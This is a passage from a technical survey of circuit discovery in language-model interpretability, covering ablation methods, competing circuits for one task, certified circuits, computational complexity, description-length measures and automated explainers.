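One test of completeness is to remove the circuit and check that the rest of the model fails at the task. A stricter test is to remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and check that the two still agree. The first circuit fails this test because, without A, it falls to 0 while the full model stays at 3.

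Minimality is awkward to test for a similar reason. Removing either A or B from the third circuit leaves the lead at 3, so a researcher who tested one component at a time would wrongly discard one of them. Since testing every combination takes too long in a large circuit, many studies report only the circuit's size. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines minimality as the circuit's share of the model's edges.

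The circuit made of B alone scores 1 although B contributes nothing when the full model runs. A researcher who found this circuit first could report a perfectly faithful circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, works backwards from the output and drops an edge whenever ablating it changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. EAP-IG, another automated method, estimates the effect of every edge from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for such methods that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG as many edges as ACDC on a copying task, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the larger Pythia models' accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC. EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so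 the ones it keeps may not connect. A method's rank on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how good its circuit for a new task will be.

### How the ablation changes the score

Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that removing a component can harm the output in two ways. Later layers lose the information the component carried, and they may also receive misleading information from whatever replaces it. For example, if a name mover's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about Alice, later layers get evidence for "Alice". Only the first kind of harm reflects how much the component matters.

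To reduce the second kind, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant vector that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a average of L(model with the component fixed at a, full model)

Here L measures the difference between the two outputs, and the average is taken over the task's prompts. They compared this optimal ablation with other kinds of ablation on the sentences about Mary and John, ablating the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small one at a time.

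| Replacement for the component's output | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with the altered-prompt method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 per cent | 0.590 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 33.0 per cent | 0.825 |
| Output on a random prompt from the task | 17.7 per cent | 0.828 |
| Output on the same sentence with different names | 88.9 per cent | 1 |
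| Optimal constant | 100 per cent | 0.907 |

Zeroing the median component did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant, so most of its apparent importance under zeroing came from the replacement value. The components' order of importance also differed noticeably between the two methods.

The effect on whole circuits can be just as large. Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, in every model except the smallest, when the edges outside the circuit carried activations from altered prompts. When those edges carried average activations instead, accuracy was between 14 and 68 per cent. When they carried zeros, accuracy fell to near chance in the larger models.

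The result also depends on which edges count as outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

None of these ablations is right for every purpose. Zeroing stops information from leaking in through the missing edges, but it puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in training. An altered prompt keeps the state closer to normal, but the missing edges still carry whatever the two prompts share, such as sentence structure, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Optimal constants carry nothing specific to the prompt, but researchers have to fit them to the task, so a circuit with thousands of missing edges gets help from thousands of fitted vectors.

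### Two circuits that share 4 per cent of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that do the same task but share as few edges as possible. They call these circuits sheaves because each has to do the task with all other edges set to zero.

Their search gives every edge e an adjustable number l_e, which a sigmoid function σ turns into a probability of keeping that edge. It samples a set of edges, zeroes the others, runs GPT-2 with its weights unchanged, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

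loss = fidelity + λ_s × sparsity + λ_c × completeness + λ_o × overlap

The fidelity term is high when the circuit gets the task wrong, the sparsity term when it keeps many edges, and the completeness term when the edges outside it can still do the task. The λs set how much each term counts. The overlap term comes in once the search has found a first circuit R:

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

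where |E| is the number of edges in the model. Keeping an edge from the first circuit now costs more than keeping a new one, which pushes the second circuit away from the first.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56 per cent | 3.97 per cent |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Accuracy of the other edges alone | 46.2 per cent | 45.8 per cent |

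Guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent accuracy. The two circuits share 96 (4.1 per cent) of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91 per cent shared between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent of their combined edges.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit, only 11 appeared in every one. When they used random starting points without the overlap term, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit.

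Other methods are unstable too. ACDC examines the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed the order, they got different circuits, which all shared 174 of 608 edges under patching and 302 of 6,951 under zeroing. Zeroing also produced larger circuits, averaging 2,195 edges compared with 353 under patching, and they were slightly less accurate.

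Chen and colleagues conclude that a task does not have a unique, or even nearly unique, mechanism. They criticise benchmarks such as MIB for rewarding ever smaller circuits, because this assumes that shrinking a circuit will eventually leave one essential core.

### Whether GPT-2 uses both circuits

According to Chen and colleagues, these circuits aren't backups of the kind involved in self-repair, because all of them are active while the model runs normally. Running each circuit alone can't show whether it is active in the full model, since B in the invented example scored perfectly alone but did nothing in the full model.

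However, removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, and accuracy still falls to 46.2 per cent. If B were an independent way of doing the task, we would expect it to keep working. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the roughly 30,000 other edges interfere with it. The search also makes this result more likely, because its completeness term favours circuits whose removal breaks the task.

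The 11 edges that all 20 circuits share reach over 90 per cent accuracy by themselves. The circuits therefore have most of a working circuit in common, although they overlap very little by a measure that counts every edge equally.

Chen and colleagues found that three of these 11 edges reach 86.7 per cent alone. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the copy suppression head, which in the full model attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs, so it should attend equally to every position and suppress each word in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the score of "John" more, which would explain why it helps here. If this is right, the head does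 the task alone by a method it doesn't use in the full model, and that method works because all the other edges are zeroed.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. A single cut already breaks the chain, so losing the chain can't explain the drop to 31 per cent. Cutting two edges must disturb other routes that run through the same edges.

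Removing all three edges from the circuits already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. A search that excluded these edges found no circuit with accuracy above 80 per cent. It found accurate circuits when every prompt mentioned the two names in the same order. On such prompts, however, a circuit can succeed by always outputting the first name (or always the second) without identifying which name is repeated, so these circuits don't show that the model could do the original task without the three edges.

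Part of the variety arises because the circuits have to meet only a weak requirement. Chen and colleagues trained a similar method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4 per cent of their edges when the goal was only to favour the right answer, and 34.0 per cent when it was to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The overlap term also accounts for some of the variety, since two circuits found without it from different random starting points shared 18.5 per cent of their edges.

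Circuits A and B also share a far larger proportion of their components than of their edges. A includes 67.7 per cent of the model's components and B includes 73.0 per cent, and the overlap between these sets is 64.2 per cent. Two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54 per cent. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how they connect the components, and explaining every component in either one would mean explaining most of the components in GPT-2.

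Chen and colleagues offer a proof that different circuits with the same accuracy should exist. They treat the effects of edges as additive, then count the possible sets of edges. If there are enough sets, two with little overlap must have nearly the same effect on the output. But the number of distinguishable effects grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so the argument weakens as the test gets larger. It also assumes that effects stay close to linear, which is doubtful when the test zeroes 96 per cent of the edges.

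The experiments show that finding one accurate circuit is no evidence that it is the only one. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs many independent circuits for the task. A useful control would be to run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with shuffled weights. If the search still found accurate circuits, their accuracy would come from the choice of edges rather than from anything GPT-2 had learned.

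### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Chen's, also found many circuits for one task but concluded that they carry out the same computation. The task is to continue a repeated sequence. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and then has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each of these five word sets on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

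In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. The gap is small but statistically reliable and appears in all five models. Someone who compared only the edges could conclude that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges that appeared under all five conditions. They added the edges that appeared for only one band, then measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

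transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

A value near 1 means the added edges help with any words, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. The results ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, so edges found only with rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The same number of random edges contributed very little, which shows that the improvement does not come just from having more edges. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the added edges appeared in all three runs for their band, which suggests that ACDC picks among many edges that would work equally well.

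The same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. They first confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, then found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both their edges and their effects.

Successful transfer alone doesn't prove that two circuits compute an answer in the same way, because two different copying procedures could both work on rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also exchanged internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. They didn't test for differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

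These results make the one-mechanism reading more plausible for Chen's circuits too, but don't settle it, because no overlap term forced the copying circuits apart. A better test would use prompts on which different procedures give different answers. For example, GPT-2 chooses the wrong name much more often when an extra sentence repeats Mary's name. If circuits A and B both made these errors on the same prompts, they would probably be detecting the repeated name in the same way. If only one did, the circuits would have to differ in more than their edges.

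### How circuits change with the prompts

A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. Each circuit in the table contains 5 per cent of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
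|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks at least as good as the separate ones on both tasks. But it shares 15 per cent of its edges only with the addition circuit, 55 per cent only with the boxes circuit, and 28 per cent with both. A researcher who assumed the prompts formed one task would get a high score and try to explain two mechanisms as one.

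This can also happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or in the passive voice instead of the active, and checked whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. For GPT-2 Small on the name task, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. Any drop larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, so some of the failures in the 86 one-way cases may be minor, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

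Edge overlap was a poor predictor of which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They estimate each edge's effect on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns of effects, and find a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, clustering mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method helps most when the variants already differ clearly.

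Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an even sharper split when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. On sentences testing subject-verb agreement, the circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap. They infer that a circuit covering every way of phrasing a task may be impossible to find. The results on copying are a reason for caution, because circuits with different edges can do the same thing. But Wu and colleagues found that one circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs on one sentence encouraged singular verbs on another, so the difference can affect behaviour.

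Circuits also change when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates, but a better estimate can reduce this variation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient between the two prompts. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each small change by the gradient at that step and add up the products. When they repeated the search on new samples, their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were similarly faithful.

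Scores for single prompts vary for a less worrying reason, which is that the full model sometimes barely responds to a change in the prompt. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's response by the full model's and measure unfaithfulness as the ratio's distance from 1. Suppose that changing "books" to "book" raises the full model's preference for a singular verb by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The responses differ by 0.20, but the ratio is 21 and the unfaithfulness is 20. On one real sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Very high unfaithfulness mostly occurs when the full model's response is tiny, so it doesn't show that the circuit is missing something important.

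### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a formal guarantee against one kind of instability. They make 1,000 random subsamples of the prompts, dropping each prompt with probability p, and run an existing search method on each subsample. If more than a share τ of the runs select an edge, they certify it as in the circuit. If more than τ leave it out, they certify it as out, and in all other cases they make no decision and exclude the edge. With 99.9 per cent confidence, a certified decision survives up to r changes to the set of prompts, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt and

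r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The formula holds because, with probability p^r, a subsample contains none of the r changed prompts, and the search then gives the same result as before. The changes can therefore lower an edge's selection rate by at most 1 − p^r. The radius is the largest r for which an edge whose selection rate started above τ must stay above one half.

In the study's image experiments, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 on larger datasets. The formula gives a radius of 59 only if each subsample drops about 99 per cent of the prompts, so the search must start with a large set.

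In experiments, certification made circuits smaller. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached 100 per cent accuracy with 12.9 per cent of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30 per cent. The theorem, however, covers only which edges the procedure selects. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful, or that no other circuit would do as well. It also doesn't cover rewriting every prompt in a new template, which changes far more than r prompts. If the original set of prompts mixes two mechanisms, the certified circuit may reliably contain both.

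### What to ask of a published circuit

A faithfulness score means little unless readers know which prompts it was measured on. They need results on templates that the search didn't use, and separate scores for each kind of prompt, since an average can hide a circuit's failure on some kinds. They also need to know what replaced the parts outside the circuit, and whether the test kept only the selected edges or the full output of their components. Scores under two different ablations are more informative than a high score under one.

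It also matters how many other circuits the researchers looked for. A study can repeat the search from several starting points, penalise overlap with the first circuit, and report what the circuits share and how well the shared part works alone. Comparing the circuit with random sets of the same number of components is useful, but a search could still find a different set that works.

Llama-2's 35 components come from a single ranking, but checking for an alternative set would take little extra work. One could set those 35 aside and test whether any combination of the remaining 1,022 reproduces the full drop in log-odds.

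## What it costs to explain a component

Explaining a circuit takes computing time for measurements and researchers' time to find and test rules. Researchers do this work once, but everyone who later uses the explanation has to work through its full length and cope with wrong predictions where it leaves behaviour unexplained.

Researchers can save time by explaining fewer components, but their account may then be less complete. Wang and colleagues, for example, left Llama-2's MLPs for later. Restoring four MLPs undid about half of the damage from the California Attack, so explaining only the attention heads would leave much of that effect unexplained.

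The work on head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small shows the trade-off between the length of an explanation and the share of the head's effect it leaves unexplained. One attention rule preserved 25 per cent of the effect. Raising that to 61 per cent took two fitted numbers for every token in the vocabulary, or about 100,000 in total. The model stores the head's QK circuit as two 768 × 64 matrices, which hold 98,304 numbers. The fitted rule is therefore slightly longer than the weights it describes, and the weights give the attention exactly. A reader may still prefer the fitted numbers, because each pair belongs to a particular token.

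### Why locating is cheaper

To rank components, researchers compute one score for each, using the same formula every time. They can score head 9 in layer 18 without first guessing what it does.

First-order patching also takes very little computation. Once the model has run on both prompts, each score requires swapping one vector and repeating the final steps. The largest of these steps is multiplication by the unembedding, which in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million. Doing this for all 1,057 components takes about 139 billion multiplications. The whole model needs about 6.6 billion per token, so scoring every component takes about as much computation as processing 21 more tokens. This is less than running the model once on the Golden Gate Bridge prompt, which has 38 words even without its punctuation and markers.

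These scores take so little compute because the later layers stay frozen. Recomputing those layers after each removal would take up to 1,057 partial runs per prompt, which would require much more compute but little extra human thought.

An explanation of an attention head needs a rule for where the head attends, a rule for what it writes, and an account of the earlier components that feed it. No formula produces these rules, so someone has to propose them, usually after studying examples, and the proposal may be wrong. Testing a rule is much easier than finding one. McDougall and colleagues could run their copy suppression test on other heads without any new ideas, but if a head scored badly, someone would still have to think of a better rule.

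### A ledger for the forbidden word

The table compares the two jobs for Llama-2-7b. The counts of components come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest is arithmetic.

| Entry | Number | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores per pair of prompts | 1,057 | 1 initial vector + 1,024 heads + 32 MLPs |
| Components to explain | 35 | 28 heads + 7 MLPs |
| Rules for these components | 63 | 2 per head + 1 per MLP |
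| Pairs of components that might interact | 595 | 35 × 34 / 2 |
| Vectors that make up the query of L18H9 | 595 | 18 layers × 33 components + 1 initial vector |
| Vectors that make up its key at the forbidden word | 595 | The same sum at another position |

(The number of pairs matches the number of vectors feeding L18H9 only by coincidence.)

The figure of 63 rules optimistically assumes that one rule is enough to explain an MLP. Each MLP in this model has three matrices of 4,096 × 11,008, which gives it more than 64 times as many weights as an attention head. The 7 MLPs hold about 94 per cent of the weights in the 35 components. A large matrix can do something simple, so these counts aren't an estimate of how long the explanations would be, but they give no reason to expect the MLPs to be easier to explain than the attention heads.

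The figure also assumes that no two components share a rule, which is pessimistic. If ten heads did the same thing, researchers could work out the rule on one head and test it on the other nine. The suppressor heads that Wang and colleagues examined differ too much for a single rule, though many of them might fall into a few groups that each share one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that setting up the ranking takes one week and finding each rule takes two weeks, for a total of 126 weeks on the rules. Moving to the 70b model raises the number of scores to 5,201, which adds computing time but little to the week of setup. Unless each rule became harder to find, the time for the rules would hardly change either, because that model's circuit has 34 components.

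The 595 pairs matter because components can have a different effect together than separately:

interaction of i and j = effect of exchanging both − effect of i alone − effect of j alone

Wang and colleagues found that components exchanged together have a larger effect than their separate scores predict, so some pairs or larger groups must interact. Measuring the interaction for every pair takes 595 more exchanges per pair of prompts, which is fewer than the original ranking took. There are 6,545 possible groups of three. Someone would again have to come up with ideas to explain the pairs with a large interaction.

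Components can also interact when one supplies another's input, which first-order patching leaves out by design. Here, at most 595 pairs can be connected this way, since information flows only from earlier components to later ones and heads in the same layer can't feed each other.

The largest omission from this count is upstream of the 35. The scores cover only direct effects at the last position, so they don't show what the 595 vectors in L18H9's query contribute to that query. They also leave out the 595 vectors in its key, because those are at the forbidden word's position. Some of these key vectors presumably carry the information that the word is forbidden, and a full explanation would have to identify them and say how they arise. This might add only a handful of components if the same few heads mark the word for every suppressor head, but it could add hundreds if each suppressor head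 relies on different ones.

### Where locating is hard too

A ranking is easy to compute, but it may not find the smallest set of components that produces a behaviour. There are about 4 × 10^65 ways to choose 35 components from 1,057, so nobody can try them all. If the components' effects simply added up, the ranking would be enough, because choosing the components with the largest effects would reach any given total with the fewest components. Interactions make the problem hard because individual scores don't show which components work only in combination.

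Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard such searches are in general. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated every neuron as a component. They called a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. They distinguished local questions, about known inputs, from global questions, about every possible input.

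| Question | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output stay the same whichever neurons, up to k from a given set, one removes? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
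| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Polynomial time | Open |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists know no polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or coNP-hard problem, and most believe none exists. For an NP-complete question, one can check a proposed answer quickly, even though finding one may be slow. For example, one can test a proposed circuit on a known input by running it. Checking that a circuit works on every possible input can be very slow, which is why the first global question belongs to a class (Σ₂ᵖ) that is probably harder still. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference between checking one input and checking all of them partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a set of test inputs and then fail on others.

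Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network has few layers or the circuit has few neurons. Finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest is also hard, under all five kinds of approximation the researchers considered. But some narrower questions are manageable. For example, a researcher can check whether ten particular suppressor heads can stand in for one another by removing every combination of them, which takes 1,024 runs per prompt.

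These are worst-case results. They show that some networks are hard to search, but a trained model may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far counts against it. Their definitions require the circuit's output to equal the network's, while studies of language models usually accept approximate agreement on average. The results extend to searches for individual neurons in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs. The results don't directly cover a search over whole heads and MLPs, which involves far fewer components.

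ACDC, which drops connections one at a time, runs in polynomial time. According to Adolfi and colleagues, it is therefore unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it, but any number of its other components may be unnecessary.

A binary search finds such a circuit quickly. It removes components from the front of an arbitrarily ordered list. The model works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more component makes it fail. Testing the midpoint, then repeating this on the half that still starts with success and ends with failure, finds such a point in about 11 tests for 1,057 components.

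*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares this guarantee with stronger ones on a toy network. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the XOR of six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v1 equals x₂, v2 and v3 equal x₁, v4 and v5 equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v6 is always 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

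| Guarantee | Example | Tests needed for n components |
|---|---|---|
| Removing some component breaks the circuit | v1 to v5 | About log n |
| Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | Up to about n² |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 | About n, under a condition |
| No working circuit has fewer components | v1 | No fast method known |

In the second example, removing either v2 or v3 breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v1, which works alone. Someone who tested one component at a time would conclude that all three were necessary.

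The condition in the third row is that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Llama-2's suppression circuit doesn't meet this condition if "working" means closely matching the full model's suppression, because the top 35 components already match that level and adding the next suppressors would overshoot it.

Hadad and colleagues also measured how much computing time a proof takes. They searched for circuits in small image classifiers and required each circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every slight change to the input image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary search that tested sampled images took 0.23 seconds per circuit, and 46.5 per cent of its circuits met the requirement. A search that proved the requirement at every step took 2,971 seconds per circuit, about 13,000 times as long, and all of its circuits met it. These circuits were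 only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters (the components in this model) rather than 16.5. The proofs depend on verification software that can't yet handle the largest models. They make the list of filters more reliable, but a researcher would still need to work out what each filter does.

### Measuring an explanation by its length

Counting components treats every component's explanation as equally long. Description length instead measures how many bits it takes to write an explanation down. Specifying which 35 components were located, out of 4 × 10^65 possible sets, takes only 218 bits, about as many as 27 characters of plain text. Writing out the weights of head L18H9 alone, at 8 bits per number, would take about 17 million bits. A useful explanation of that head would be far shorter than its weights and much more informative than its name.

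Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, define a compositional description length with three terms:

length = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

Explaining a model's behaviour through its parts has three costs: stating which part feeds which (the wiring), specifying what each part computes, and translating the parts into terms a person understands (the interpretation). Software can calculate the first two because they depend only on the model and the chosen way of dividing it. The cost of interpretation depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

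The measure sets a limit on the unexplained share. An explanation must reconstruct what each part does to within a chosen error, and the shortest one that does so counts as the best. Allowing a larger error can shorten the explanation, so the measure makes the trade-off between length and accuracy explicit.

Their example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for every number and 16 bits for every part or wire, and leave out the cost of interpretation. Treated as one part, the classifier is a 4 × 64 matrix. It can also be split into three parts: a shared part that reduces 32 features to 4 numbers, an animal part that takes those 4 numbers, and a colour part that takes the same 4 numbers and the other 32 features. In a refined version, the colour part uses only the other 32 features, because it doesn't need the shared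 numbers. The last row of the table is a further step that isn't in the paper.

| Division | Parts | Bits for wiring | Bits for parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 1 | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Three parts, colour reads the shared numbers | 3 | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Three parts, colour separate | 3 | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |
| Two parts, one for animals and one for colours | 2 | 112 | 1,024 | 1,136 |

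The shortest list has a single part, a table that takes 2,048 bits to describe. The parts in the refined three-part version average 533 bits each, and the total is smaller even though the wiring takes three times as many bits. The single table is longer because half its numbers are zeros, for features that don't affect a given score.

But using more parts doesn't always save bits. Because the classifier is linear, multiplying the shared part and the animal part together gives a single 2 × 32 table. This is the two-part version, and it saves another 608 bits. A person might still find three parts easier to follow if the 4 numbers between them stood for something familiar, such as fur or feathers. That benefit belongs to the interpretation term, which the calculation leaves out.

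The same problem affects the count of 35. Someone could call the 28 heads one suppression module and report 8 components instead of 35, without making the explanation any shorter. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a measure that would prevent this because it includes both the number of components active on an input and their total rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they act. Merging two components lowers the number of components but generally leaves the total rank about the same.

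Nobody yet has a fully satisfactory measure of how simple a component's computation is. Bushnaq and colleagues, who look for short descriptions of a model's weights, say they lack a principled, general one. They point out that describing the weights used on an input is only a stand-in for describing the computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also show how a short description can be worthless. One could invent a separate component for every input in a dataset, each built to reproduce the model's output on that input and inactive on all others. The outputs would match perfectly, but the components would only form a lookup table. For the forbidden-word task, a table of the model's top answers to 2,634 prompts needs about 15 bits per answer, or 39,510 bits. That is less than a four-hundredth of the bits needed to write out L18H9, and the table reproduces all of those answers, but it can't predict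 the answer to a new prompt. To exclude such tables, they require that removing any combination of the components an input doesn't need leave the output unchanged. They are unsure how strictly to enforce this, because a very strict test can also reject short descriptions that are accurate in almost every case.

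## Lowering the cost with automated explainers and other units of analysis

Explaining Llama-2's suppression circuit component by component would take about 63 rules, and so far people have had to find such rules by hand. Researchers are trying to reduce this work by having software propose the rules, or by dividing the model into parts that need shorter ones. Neither approach helps much if the resulting explanation no longer predicts what the model does.

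### Programs in place of attention patterns

A short computer program can describe where a head attends. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to write Python programs that take a sentence and return a table of attention weights. For each head, Claude wrote programs based on a summary of the head's attention on sentences from a collection of simple stories, then revised the best one once after seeing where it had done well and badly. The programs for all 1,664 heads in the four models studied cost about $150, or 9 cents a head.

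The researchers scored each program by how far its weights overlap with the head's:

overlap = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

A_ij is the weight the head gives position j when it is at position i, and Â_ij is the program's weight. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.7 of its attention and the first word 0.3, while the program gives "Mary" everything. The minimums add up to 0.7 and the maximums to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.54. The average for the best program per head was 0.69 in GPT-2 Small, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in Llama-3.2-3B. An overlap of 0.69 means that the program puts about 82 per cent of the attention where the head puts it. (The paper's appendix gives lower averages, 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama.)

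In TinyLlama, the best program for a head was one Claude had written for a different head in 99.9 per cent of cases. By the appendix's figures, choosing from the whole library raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67. This suggests that many heads can share a rule, which would reduce the work of explaining them. It also means that Claude did poorly at inferring a head's rule from its examples, and that much of the fit came from trying hundreds of programs.

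Overlap shows only that a program resembles the head's attention, so Hayes and colleagues put the programs into the models to test whether the resemblance is good enough. The program supplied the attention weights, and the head's own OV circuit still determined the head's output. They began with the heads whose programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so a 16 per cent increase means that the model gives the correct next token about 14 per cent less probability. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models did about as well as before with 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced.

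Giving heads programs of the wrong kind raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced. But this is a weak control. Many heads put nearly all their attention on the first word of a text when there is nothing to copy, and a wrong program does new harm by making such a head copy from somewhere else.

Deleting the heads is a much harder control. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs. On the benchmarks, programs and deletion gave nearly the same accuracy up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and about half in GPT-2. Over that range, the benchmarks provide almost no evidence that the programs capture what the heads do, because deleting the heads works about as well. Each benchmark also has only 200 questions, too few to detect a difference of a few percentage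 points. The programs beat deletion on perplexity at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, so some of them preserve something useful. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are simple and that a substantial share of heads have an overlap below 0.6.

These programs also address an easier problem than the one the Llama-2 researchers couldn't solve. A program's only input is the text. For the suppressor head L18H9, a program could search the system prompt for a ban and attend to the banned word. It might match the head's attention well, but it wouldn't explain how the model recognises a ban. The copy suppression head L10H7 is harder to reproduce, because it attends to whichever earlier word the model is about to predict. A program that did this from text alone would have to predict the next word itself, so it would need to contain a language model.

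### Language model agents as explainers

An agent can run experiments on a component as well as write a rule from examples. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 small circuits with 163 components whose roles are known. Each circuit began as a short program that a compiler turned into a transformer. The circuits' creators then retrained the transformers to make their weights look more natural, while keeping each step of the program in its assigned component.

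The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to observe the component's activity, proposes a role, and designs an ablation or patching experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns the component to one of five categories, summarizes its role in a sentence, and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

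| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74 per cent | 79 per cent | 76 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Score for descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
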